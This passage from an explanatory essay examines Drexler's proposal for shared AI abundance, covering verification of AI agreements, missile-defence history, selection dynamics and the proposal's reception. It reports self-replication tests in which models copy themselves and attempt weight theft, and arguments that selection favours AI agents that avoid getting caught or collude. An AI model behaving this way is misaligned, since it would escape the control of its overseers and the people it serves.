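B may have secrets too. If the agreement also banned models that could help make biological weapons, B's test questions might contain dangerous knowledge. And if A saw the questions in advance, it could train its model to pass the test. The neutral centre would therefore hide the test from A as well as the model from B.

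A verifier can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If only one in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3%. Sampling is therefore more likely to catch a large training run, which produces many records, than a brief violation.

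The records also have to account for all the chips' time. If the declared work needed only 70% of the centre's capacity, A would have to explain how the other 30% was used. Even a perfect account of this centre would not rule out a hidden one elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, for which states would need intelligence agencies and whistleblowers as well as devices.

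### What inspectors can do now

Parts of this method already work. Harack reports that the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have shown that organisations can inspect code together and then run it on private data from each of them. They used confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips that keeps data hidden while the chip processes it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against the United States or China, because its designers did not build it to resist attacks by a great power.

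Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify detailed rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread a large training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. But they expect only limited verification of AI weapons, even after five years. Armies don't want rivals examining their weapons, and mobile devices are harder to monitor than buildings. This is a serious problem for Drexler, who needs inspectors to verify drones and missiles as well as data centres.

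Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check large AI projects, each of which could in principle be enough alone. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work need little new technology, but they depend on people talking or making mistakes. Network taps and physical sensors could monitor chips from outside, and security features could report on them from inside. Baker and colleagues expect that determined cheats could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

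Equipment outside the chips could arrive much sooner than new features inside them. Harack and colleagues think developers could build and install some external devices within months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. It cites an estimate that chips able to measure their own computing would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide use. AI might shorten the design work, but countries would still have to replace or modify millions of chips. Ansari also warns that such hardware requirements are easiest to impose while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, a concentration that may not last.

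Results from 2026 are encouraging but preliminary. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A program that had learned only from these recordings then detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a centre with 100,000 chips would have about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors might be able to ignore isolated alarms, because training a large model would set off thousands at once.

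The test used a small model on a single chip. Kimpson found that the method can fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the permitted work. Measuring how much computing a chip has done is harder than recognising training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on hidden work.

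The devices also have to be trustworthy. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway for a data centre's external cables that doesn't require a processor trusted by both sides. Optical splitters would let the operator see every fingerprint that goes to the inspectors, so neither side would have to trust the other's account of what the device was sending. The designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The gateway would make it hard to send out the results of secret work, but wouldn't by itself prevent the work.

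### What a proof of security covers

Drexler's list of future capabilities begins with provably secure software, and his 2019 report cites an existing example, seL4, as "unhackable". seL4 is the core of an operating system, the part that controls what other programs can do and which parts of memory they can reach. In 2009, Australian researchers completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code did exactly what their specification required.

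seL4's security has held up in practice. In an American military research programme, professional hackers had control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer system, but seL4 prevented them from reaching the flight controls.

Calling seL4 "unhackable" is still too strong, because the proof holds only if the processor works as its designers intended. In 2018, researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in many common processors that let attackers read secrets from memory even when the software was correct. The proof also doesn't cover information that leaks through the time an operation takes, or mistakes in the programs running on top of seL4. Even on a perfectly secure computer, a thief can log in with a password that an employee was persuaded to reveal.

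The original proof also took years of expert labour, and a modern web browser has thousands of times as much code. Drexler expects AI to write programs and their proofs together, which could greatly reduce this labour. People would still have to decide what the programs should do and replace old machines that can't run them.

Much present-day hacking succeeds because organisations don't take precautions they have long known about. Cyberattacks by people using AI agents rose in autumn 2026, but Britain's cyber agency said that good practice would stop nearly all of those it had seen, according to a CyberScoop report that November. This supports Drexler's view that defenders can win with enough effort.

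### How rivals have responded to missile defence

Missile defence is the closest historical test of Drexler's idea, and the results are discouraging. When the Soviet Union began building a missile shield around Moscow in the 1960s, the United States responded partly by putting multiple warheads on its missiles. In 1972, the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited such shields, because each feared the other's shield would make its own deterrent useless.

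The fear makes sense even if the shield is weak. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival can intercept 100. In a full attack, 900 get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 900 on the ground, it can intercept the 100 that remain. The shield could therefore be very useful to the rival in a first strike, even though it gives almost no protection against a surprise attack. This fear would remain even if inspectors confirmed that the interceptors could not hit cities.

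The United States left the treaty in 2002 and deployed 44 interceptors, mainly against North Korea. Russia had well over 1,000 deployed warheads, but in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile as answers to American missile defence. China has also expanded its nuclear forces. In May 2025, Russia and China jointly called Golden Dome, the planned American shield, "deeply destabilizing". Both countries may have wanted new weapons anyway, but their public complaints fit Jervis's theory.

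Drexler could reply that these shields were one-sided and far too small to replace deterrence. If both countries built overwhelming defences together, neither would need to threaten retaliation. The transition would be difficult because each side's shield would have to grow without ever making a first strike attractive. A delay of a few months at one country's factories could upset the balance. The countries could reduce the danger by cutting their offensive weapons first, although neither would then have full protection for a while.

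### What inspectors achieved under past treaties

Inspection has worked well for weapons that are large and easy to count. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. Harack and colleagues say new methods of verifying missiles helped make the agreement possible. For 13 years, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched the gates of a factory in Utah. The Americans could X-ray part of a missile's container to check that the missile inside was a permitted type without studying its whole design.

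The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules. Inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid their shape, an example of structured transparency. The two countries carried out 328 inspections in about nine years.

Both agreements ended despite good inspection. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty. Russia denied it, and the treaty ended in 2019. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Cheating that inspectors can detect may still continue if nobody is willing to punish it, and either side can usually leave a treaty.

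Rules on activities with both civilian and military uses have a worse record. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear technology to military use. But before 1991, the agency inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq pursued a bomb elsewhere. Governments responded by giving inspectors more information and wider access in countries that agreed to it. An AI treaty would face the same problem with hidden data centres. It would also face a problem that missile inspectors never had, because copying a forbidden model takes far less time than building a missile.

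### Who would control the guards

A system that monitored everyone's physical capabilities and stopped every serious threat could also stop anyone from resisting it. If one organisation ran it, that organisation would have the main power of Bostrom's singleton. Drexler claims in *Coercive Cooperation* that AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". His example is a system that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and intervenes before anyone can make a pandemic virus. The same surveillance and force could help a government crush its opponents. Drexler recognises that such powers suggest a dystopia, but answers that dystopias have many possible causes and that controlling the use of power will itself require advanced AI.

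One safeguard is to limit the information the system collects. A gene-synthesis machine could check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and report only the matches, so nobody would have a record of every scientist's work. Access could also expire unless the parties renewed it. A chip that lets inspectors stop a forbidden training run might also let them shut down a hospital's computers. Baker and colleagues urge caution about devices that both verify and enforce, and recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action.

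Dividing control in this way protects people only if the voting rules are right. Suppose three powers share control of the system. If all three must agree, each can veto action against itself, so the system can't restrain any of them. If two votes are enough, any two can disarm the third. The United Nations Security Council gives each of its five permanent members a veto, and it has never authorised force against one of them.

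Revocable access has a similar weakness, although a country that could never withdraw its consent would be ruled by the system. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month, and tested a bomb in 2006. Its withdrawal warned other countries but did not stop the programme. A warning may be enough if the others have strong defences or can build them quickly, and Drexler expects implementation capacity to make that possible.

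Drexler's later essays suggest a looser arrangement than the impartial services he described in 2019. Great powers would keep their autonomy, run their own defences and share only the information they had agreed to share, so no single controller would be necessary. This arrangement would also be weaker than a world police force. The United States could learn from shared information that China was building too many missiles, but if a laboratory in a third country were making a virus, governments might have only hours to act and could take longer than that to agree.

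For other countries, two controllers that acted together might be little different from one. If the United States and China jointly ran the inspections and decided when to intervene, Brazil would have no more say than under a single world government. Even with its own inspectors and copy of the monitoring software, Brazil would be secure against the two of them only if it could also refuse an intervention on its territory, and that power would let it protect a laboratory that was making a virus.

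## Population and selection models of how abundance could be used up

Rival powers could share the wealth from AI, defend their shares successfully and still end up poor or powerless. The number of people or machines living on the wealth might grow until nobody had much, or the owners who expanded fastest might gradually acquire nearly all of it. In either case, the last premise of Drexler's argument, that the surplus lasts, would be false.

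### When claimants multiply faster than wealth

The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until it presses against the food supply. If a village gets a better plough, more of its children survive, and once they have families of their own, each villager eats no better than before. More generally, suppose output grows at a rate g and population at a rate n. Income per head after t years is then

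y₀e^((g − n)t),

where y₀ is income per head at the start. If n stays above g, income falls until people can only just support themselves, a level that economists call subsistence.

Even a thousandfold gain would then be temporary, because ten doublings multiply a population by 1,024. A human population growing at 1% a year would take about 700 years to double ten times, but anyone with enough computers can copy a program in hours. The copies need chips and electricity, which take longer to produce. Suppose output doubled every year, as in Binder's automated economy, while the number of digital minds with a claim on it doubled every month. If the minds started with a thousand times what they needed to keep running, they would reach subsistence in about 11 months.

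People have escaped this trap since about 1800 because output grew faster than Malthus expected and population grew more slowly. Bostrom (2009) notes that fertility has fallen sharply in rich countries. When he wrote, world population was growing at just over 1% a year and output at about 3%. At those rates, income per head doubles about every 35 years. But he adds that people's present instincts about having children do not maximise the number of their descendants, and that evolution takes many generations to change those instincts.

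Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* discusses Hanson's suggestion that the modern era is a brief interlude between two Malthusian periods. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per head must eventually stop rising, and renewed population growth could then bring it back down.

### An economy of copied minds

Hanson described such an economy in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about software copies of human brains, which he calls ems. If a copied accountant earns $50 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, whoever makes another copy gains $49 an hour. People therefore keep making copies until competition pushes the wage down to about $1. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people and to work long hours for little more than the cost of their hardware. The economy would meanwhile grow extremely fast.

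A human accountant could not live on $1 an hour, but a human who owned some of the computers would get rich. Bostrom makes this distinction between workers and owners in the chapter of *Superintelligence* on "multipolar" outcomes, in which several powers survive the arrival of machine intelligence. He compares workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Unlike horses, people own land and shares, so a small human population could have an enormous income without working. To stay rich, its members would have to keep their property and avoid dividing it among too many heirs.

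The Malthusian argument therefore depends on who has a claim to the wealth. Making a million copies of a translation program does not divide the wealth among more claimants, because the program has no right to a share. But if a country gave digital minds citizenship and a basic income, those that copied themselves fastest would collect most of the money. Drexler's services avoid this problem as long as the law treats them as equipment. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) recommends against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to influence which systems spread.

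### Getting richer while losing ground

Control of the wealth can shift even if nobody gets poorer. Biologists describe this kind of change with replicator dynamics, in which a type that grows faster than the others makes up a growing share of the total. Let x be a group's share of all resources, and s the amount by which its growth rate exceeds everyone else's. Then

dx/dt = sx(1 − x),

and the ratio of the group's holdings to everyone else's grows in proportion to e^(st).

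Suppose a group starts with 1% of the world's resources and grows 5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else. The ratio of its resources to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99, so the group reaches half of the total after ln 99/0.05, or about 92 years, and 99% after another 92. If everyone else's resources grow at 3% a year, they are almost 16 times as rich as they were at the start when the group reaches half. The group still has less than 11% after 50 years, so the others may not notice a problem for decades.

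A similar shift could undo Drexler's equal division without anyone breaking the agreement. Suppose A and B each start with 500 and earn a continuous return of 10% a year. A spends half its earnings, while B reinvests everything. After 44 years, A has 4,500 and B has 40,500, so B has reached the 90% share it might once have had to fight for. A is nine times as rich as when it signed the agreement but may no longer be able to refuse B's demands. If A's leaders could see this coming, they would have the usual reason for a declining power to attack early.

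*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction between income and influence to humanity as a whole. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich but lose their say over what the economy and government do. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even their basic needs. Relative disempowerment can lead to the absolute kind when people compete for something scarce. If a family's income rises tenfold while AI companies bid up the price of land a hundredfold, the family can afford only a tenth as much land as before.

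This could happen without any AI system seizing power. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP and about 60% of GDP goes to workers, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did the work, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to respond to their citizens. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone a generous income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes or labor.

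Competition makes it difficult to keep requiring human approval, because companies and armies that wait for it may lose to those that don't. Owning capital at the start may not be enough protection. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

*Gradual Disempowerment* explains how people could lose influence but does not estimate how likely this is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they assume technology will keep advancing without interruption while people lose control. Voters and governments might interrupt it. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though this probably makes them less competitive. But a country can tolerate expensive electricity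 for a long time, while falling behind in AI might leave it unable to defend itself.

Relative disempowerment is compatible with paretotopia. People could live very comfortably in such a world and have no means of making it last.

### What competition might favour

Competition can also change what the winners are like. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom considered which traits digital minds might lose if they competed without restraint. Music, humour and play may have helped our ancestors win friends and mates, but a copied worker might earn more without them. In a bleaker scenario, minds hand over one function after another to specialised software until none of them is conscious, though the economy keeps growing. He wanted a singleton to prevent outcomes like these.

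Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of agriculture is a historical example. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. An evolutionary future need not be bad. Many people today would choose the civilisation that farming made possible, though the people who lived through the change could not choose or refuse it.

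Selection might even remove the preferences that are supposed to make sharing attractive. Assadi cites Drexler's argument that great wealth makes more bargains acceptable, but warns that people's diminishing satisfaction from wealth is a feature of modern human psychology and may change. If some owners are content with a comfortable life while others value each additional unit of wealth as much as the last, the second group has more reason to reinvest and will probably come to own more. In the thousandfold case, these owners would gamble on dominance at slightly better than even odds, so abundance would gradually shift power to the people it restrains least.

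In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates competition between human and AI labour from competition between values, which people often confuse. He expects human labour to lose almost completely to AI, but human values could still succeed if AI worked on people's behalf, much as a parent can hire a stronger person to guard a child. The harder problem is that some values may themselves be a disadvantage. His extreme case is an agent with "locust-like" values, which cares only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, so it could expand faster than someone who wanted to live in that galaxy.

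A bargain can end an ordinary arms race because both sides would prefer to avoid it, but an agent that wants the race for its own sake has nothing to gain from a bargain. Carlsmith admits that his example is extreme, and he doubts that a world of such agents would be entirely worthless, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious. He worries that competition could push less extreme agents in the same direction.

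Hendrycks expects pressure of this kind much sooner, among ordinary AI products. Natural selection needs only variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how quickly types spread. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and may earn more, so other companies copy it. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

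That conclusion depends on what buyers and governments reward. If fines for lawbreaking were large and inspectors usually caught offenders, the law-abiding agent would spread faster. Hendrycks's argument is a reason to enforce laws well, but it cannot show that enforcement will fail.

### Services made to order

Drexler can reply that developers select AI systems for performance, so a translation service has no drive to multiply, and people make more copies only if they want more translation. This is a good answer to the claim that every capable system will try to reproduce, but it does not rule out selection. Hendrycks points out that a type can persist without reproducing itself. Google Chrome does not copy itself, yet it displaced Internet Explorer because people preferred it, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same underlying technology.

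Selection by customers is more like farming than life in the wild. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on how far natural selection can explain the development of AI, notes that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals. Cattle are numerous because farmers breed them, and their numbers have given them no power over farmers. AI services might likewise become very common and remain under human control. But a farmer can measure how much milk a cow gives, while a customer may not be able to tell good financial advice from advice that only sounds good. Hendrycks expects selection to favour systems that appear useful as well as systems that are actually useful.

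A person could also deliberately build software that pays for its own copies. Researchers have tested whether AI models have the skills this would require. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in China reported that two open-weight models, given suitable tools and told to copy themselves, did so in 50% and 90% of trials. RepliBench, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divided the problem into 20 groups of tasks, such as renting computers and stealing a model's parameters. In 15 of the groups, the best of five models had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts. The models still had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running.

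Both tests are old by AI standards, and today's models are much more capable. The tests also measured only whether a model could copy itself. How fast a population of copies could grow, and whether it could gain a share of the world's resources, would depend on whether each copy could earn more than its computers cost and avoid being shut down.

### Copying a rival's strategy

People with good values might also keep up with their competitors by copying what they do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called this the strategy-stealing assumption. In the earlier example, A could match B by reinvesting all its earnings and spending them later. This would not require a world authority, but A's people would have to keep postponing their enjoyment of the wealth until B stopped competing. Abundance they could not spend would give them little reason to keep the peace.

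Patience also fails when a strategy risks destroying what the patient side wants to protect. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, an online comment, illustrates this with a small game between two players, A and B. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and both losing at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and any other result at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same choices. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

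B expects 1.8 from pressing the button and 1.5 from passing, so it will press if it gets the chance. A therefore expects 1.2 from passing, 1.8 from pressing and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders. A could have copied B's strategy, but it surrenders because it cares more about avoiding ruin than B does. A power that values human survival could lose to a more reckless rival in the same way, even with equally good technology.

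### Shelter from competition

Strong defence would let a society opt out of the competition. Assadi gives the example of hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean, who kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Once ships improved, the sea no longer protected most of them. A society that opted out today would need defences against everything its neighbours might invent, and those neighbours might be growing much faster.

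Secure borders can also contain a Malthusian collapse. If B's population doubles ten times while its share of the wealth stays at 500, B's people become about a thousand times poorer on average, but A's people lose nothing. Borders protect A in this way only if new claimants draw solely on the property of whoever created them. B's poor majority might also see A's wealth as a good reason to attack.

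Defence does less to stop a fast-growing power from gaining share if some resources are still unclaimed. B could take most of the solar system without attacking A. This kind of growth would end once every resource had an owner who could defend it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could in principle keep them indefinitely. That would make any division permanent, whether fair or unfair, and encourage a race to claim stars first. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people predict that defence will have the advantage in space.

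### Rules and who enforces them

Assadi identifies three ways to avoid an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence. Without any of these, he finds it hard to see how competition could be kept from shaping the future. As an illustration, suppose each has an even chance of failing, given that the previous ones have failed. If an evolutionary future follows when all three fail, its probability is at least 12.5%. Drexler wants a distributed outcome without a world government, and giving up that option raises the minimum to 25%.

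Rules that limit copying or resource claims do not always need a central enforcer. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for fishing spots and moving along one spot each day. They watched one another and enforced the rules themselves. A few powers that owned nearly all the world's AI chips might do something similar, since each could limit copying at home and inspect the others' data centres. The fishers' task was easier, though, because everyone could see a boat in the wrong place.

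Enforcement also has to work faster than cheats can grow. Suppose a group with a millionth of the world's resources secretly breaks a limit on copying while everyone else's resources stay constant. It needs 20 doublings to match everyone else combined. If each doubling takes a month, inspectors who come once a year will find it holding about 0.4% of all resources, and the others can still stop it. If each takes two weeks, which is close to the limit Binder calculated for energy supply, the group matches everyone else after 40 weeks and the inspectors arrive nearly three months too late.

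Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating AI systems that would restrain any system trying to dominate the rest. This arrangement would spread enforcement among many parties, as a distributed outcome requires. But the group would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and its members might collude against people. Hendrycks also wants companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove the competitive pressure. Kulveit and colleagues also conclude that limits on AI influence depend on international coordination, because countries that adopted them would give up economic benefits and could fall behind countries that did not.

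These remedies differ in how much central power they need. A country can decide for itself to save more, defend its territory or refuse AI systems the right to own property. A few leading powers can agree to limit copying if inspections are quick and all of them want the agreement to last. But if one power wants unlimited growth for its own sake, the others must either shelter from it or force it to stop. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require constraining such competitors a good deal, and he worries that the constraints could turn into tyranny or stagnation. A coalition able to impose such constraints everywhere would have the power over evolution that Bostrom wanted a singleton to have, even if its members remained rivals in everything else.

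## How the proposal was received

Most of the public response to Drexler has come from a small circle of people who write about AI risk online and read one another's work. They may have persuaded each other, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. Their reviews are better evidence of which parts of his argument informed readers have examined closely.

### The reviews of 2019

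Rohin Shah read the 2019 report three or four times because he had trouble understanding it, and wrote a summary that EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* recommends as "very clear". He focused on the early chapters, which he found more important for understanding the model, and said less about the later ones, some of which cover strategy.

Other reviewers also wrote mainly about agents. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo valued the model more as a research agenda than as a forecast. His summary of Drexler's view includes one political point, that AI services would make it much easier to stop people from building dangerous agents "if the political will can be mustered".

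Hanson found three critics of the report (Shah, Ngo and the blogger Peter McCluskey) and complained in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that people who study AI risk too often ignore the history of software and business. McCluskey had wondered whether readers underestimated Drexler's model because decentralised systems are hard to picture, but he gave the idea little weight. One reason was that Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another leading writer on AI risk, did not seem especially prone to underestimating markets. Hanson thought it "crazy cultish" to rely so much on two people's resistance to bias.

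Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, recalled Drexler saying a few years earlier that his work was getting a "mixed reception". Alexander found the ideas close to common sense and worried that he had not thought of them when he read Bostrom's book in 2014. But some people he showed his review to still thought superintelligent agents were more likely than superintelligent services, and he reached no firm conclusion.

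Ngo, Hanson and Alexander did not discuss whether abundance would lead rival powers to share. The report they reviewed barely raised the subject, so their silence was not a rejection.

A few readers questioned the strategy. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had read earlier drafts, asked in the discussion of Shah's summary why the world would get a period of "unopposed preparation" to build defences. If people could assemble a dangerous agent from the first powerful services, the agent and the defences would appear at the same time. Shah agreed that the point was important and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

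Another online critic, responding to Drexler's talk on superintelligence, doubted that rivals would deter each other. The critic argued that the United States might make a breakthrough in AI hardware and keep it secret, so that even if its software leaked, no other country could run it as well. The critic added that if deterrence worked but only a few people had full access to the services, everyone else might live under rulers they could never remove. Similar concerns appear in much of the later debate about concentrated power, but no major review focused on either objection.

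### Whether events proved Drexler right

Language models renewed debate about the proposal in 2023. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* credited Drexler's report with changing many people's thinking about AI, but argued that it had neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses.

In the discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one reader argued that Yudkowsky had been a better forecaster than Drexler. In 2017, Yudkowsky had imagined a single system that learned to hide its plans from its developers. The reader conceded that AI could have become a market of modular services, but wrote, "Instead we have three big labs with three big foundation models." The reader added that copies of GPT-4 shared the same memories and, apart from the influence of their prompts, the same values, so they would probably not divide into factions. The post's author answered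 that GPT-4 was not plotting anything and was "just a bounded service", as Drexler had described. The two considered making a bet and checking again in two years.

Drexler and his critic were describing the same product but disagreed about which of its features mattered. Drexler correctly predicted that companies would sell AI largely as services, and a few general models came to supply most of those services, as his critic had predicted.

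In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler wrote that his framework had "anticipated this direction". The same essay says that his work "is not an exercise in prediction", so it is hard to know what would have counted against it. His evidence also concerns only the design of AI systems. Even if every company organised its AI as he recommends, that would not show that two governments would share the proceeds.

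### Cotton-Barratt's appraisal

In early 2026, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, published the fullest sympathetic account of Drexler's recent work, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. He wrote that he had been reading Drexler for more than a decade, and compared the effect to learning how economies work and then finding much science fiction hollow because its worlds leave out too much of what must happen offstage.

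He warned readers that the essays are abstract and dense and avoid some questions. He thought people often reject them after mistaking an unfamiliar idea for a simpler one that is obviously wrong. He had once hoped that other writers would explain Drexler's ideas to wider audiences, but now thinks readers need to work the ideas out for themselves. His articles on nuclear war and on the components of agency came partly from doing so.

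Cotton-Barratt calls Drexler's political approach "strategic judo" because it uses the momentum of powerful governments instead of opposing it. Drexler wants to change the situation so that these governments produce good results for everyone by pursuing their own interests. Many possible futures would be better for everyone than the present, and an arms race is a bad bet for all sides. Cooperation should become easier as technology advances and people understand these facts better. Cotton-Barratt says the powerful would then "inevitably" push towards good outcomes, but Drexler is more cautious and says cooperation will not come automatically.

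He lists six questions about which Drexler says little:

- When would people want agents, even if powerful alternatives existed?
- How concentrated will the economy become if only a few companies can afford the largest models?
- Which effects of AI will come first?
- How could such a world go badly wrong?
- Where does the path branch, and what could people do to influence which branch the world takes?
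- Which technical or policy work would be most valuable?

Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that Drexler touches on several of these. On the third, for example, Drexler has given the order in which he expects AI to deliver secure software, inspection, production and defence. But the gaps are serious for the political argument, because a country that wants agents may not be content with services, and a single company that supplied everybody could choose whether to share. Cotton-Barratt would also like someone to describe realistic scenarios for the strategic transformation and concrete steps towards a Paretotopian world.

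### Harsher replies

Cotton-Barratt first recommended Drexler's 2026 synthesis as a starting point, but readers on the forum LessWrong objected. One thought it read like "AI slop" and reported that a detection program had classified much of it as machine-written, though Drexler had already disclosed Claude's part in the drafting. A more serious complaint was that the synthesis relied on large, vague metaphors and did not explain how anything would work. Another reader asked Drexler to substantiate his claim that AI would produce "rock-solid" software, and dismissed as a truism his statement that expanding implementation capacity creates a hypercapable world.

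Some of the criticism rested on misreadings. Drexler had written that optimisation means minimising the use of resources. The second reader objected that optimisation doesn't mean minimising, because a salesman tries to maximise sales. But a salesman can try to sell as much as possible on a small travel budget. Drexler says in the synthesis that complex ideas "almost always round to false" as they spread, and this is a fair example. But compressing 27 essays into one, as the synthesis does, also makes such misreadings more likely.

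Cotton-Barratt took the responses as strong evidence that newcomers should start elsewhere, and changed his recommendation. He had found the synthesis useful for seeing how the ideas connect, but realised that it might only help readers who already knew them.

A participant in the 2019 discussion said that Drexler ignored important questions even when people put them to him, and found this "totally inexplicable". Cotton-Barratt suggested that Drexler might think others were better placed to answer, or that the questions distracted from his main message, but stressed that this was a guess. Drexler did respond to some people. He commented on drafts of Ngo's review, and he answered Shah by email and let him publish extracts. But private replies are of little use to later readers, and the public essays leave several of the questions open.

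On the EA Forum, a critic cited a comparison of seven futurists' forecasts from 1995. Drexler came last, having predicted complete nanotechnology, uploaded minds and a large space economy by 2026. Cotton-Barratt replied that he reads Drexler for ideas about what future technologies could look like, not for dates, and that the forecasts would look much better if most of them came true within another 30 years. The critic was confident that no more than one would. The record is a good reason to distrust Drexler's timetables, which matters because the abundance argument needs at least a rough timetable.

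### Those who built on the argument

The clearest development of the Paretotopian idea comes from the Foresight Institute, a technology organisation in California. Its book *Gaming the Future*, by Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, introduces "paretotropism" in the chapter *1. Meet the Players*. The book argues that voluntary exchange moves civilisation towards worlds that are generally better for everyone, much as plants grow towards light. A footnote credits Drexler with taking the idea further by arguing that large gains from cooperation make fights over shares less attractive.

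This is real influence, but not an independent endorsement, because Drexler and Peterson helped found the institute in 1986 and Miller worked with Drexler on the software markets that preceded the services model.

The book also differs from Drexler in relying on voluntary agreements, whereas he would put pressure on governments that refuse to cooperate. It explains that even a plan with a larger total benefit will meet resistance from anyone it leaves worse off. If Alice expects Bob to resist, she may try to weaken him first, and Bob may attack because he expects her to. Drexler wants to avoid such traps too. Foresight Institute's *9. Welcome New Players*, a later chapter, treats AI systems as participants with goals of their own, whereas Drexler hopes that people will use them mainly as services.

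Other writers have borrowed individual parts of Drexler's work. Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind cited the services model as a precedent for their patchwork of agents, and Assadi used the abundance argument in his discussion of evolutionary futures. About half of the 12 essays Drexler published between June 2024 and June 2025 were mainly about technology, and those have found readers too. The online discussion *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* refers to his work on shared stores of knowledge that people and AI systems could keep up to date.

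The term "coercive cooperation" appears in a 2026 strategy proposal addressed mainly to France, Britain and the European Union. It recommends that they form a coalition and announce in advance which AI projects would provoke them to intervene, so that analysts and voters elsewhere come to see cooperation as safer. Announcing such a threshold is much closer to a threat than what Drexler recommends in *Coercive Cooperation*. He advises against a visibly confrontational stance and prefers warnings about the natural dangers of a race.

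The shared phrase does not prove that the idea came from Drexler, because the political scientist Lisa Martin had used the phrase as the title of a 1992 book about how states persuade others to join economic sanctions.

Reaching a similar conclusion does not show Drexler's influence. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a plan by Hendrycks and colleagues for deterrence by sabotage, drew on the history of nuclear strategy and was published in March 2025, two months before Drexler's essay on coercion. Anyone who studies two nuclear powers might conclude, without having read Drexler, that each would resist the other's bid for dominance.

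### How rival camps would answer

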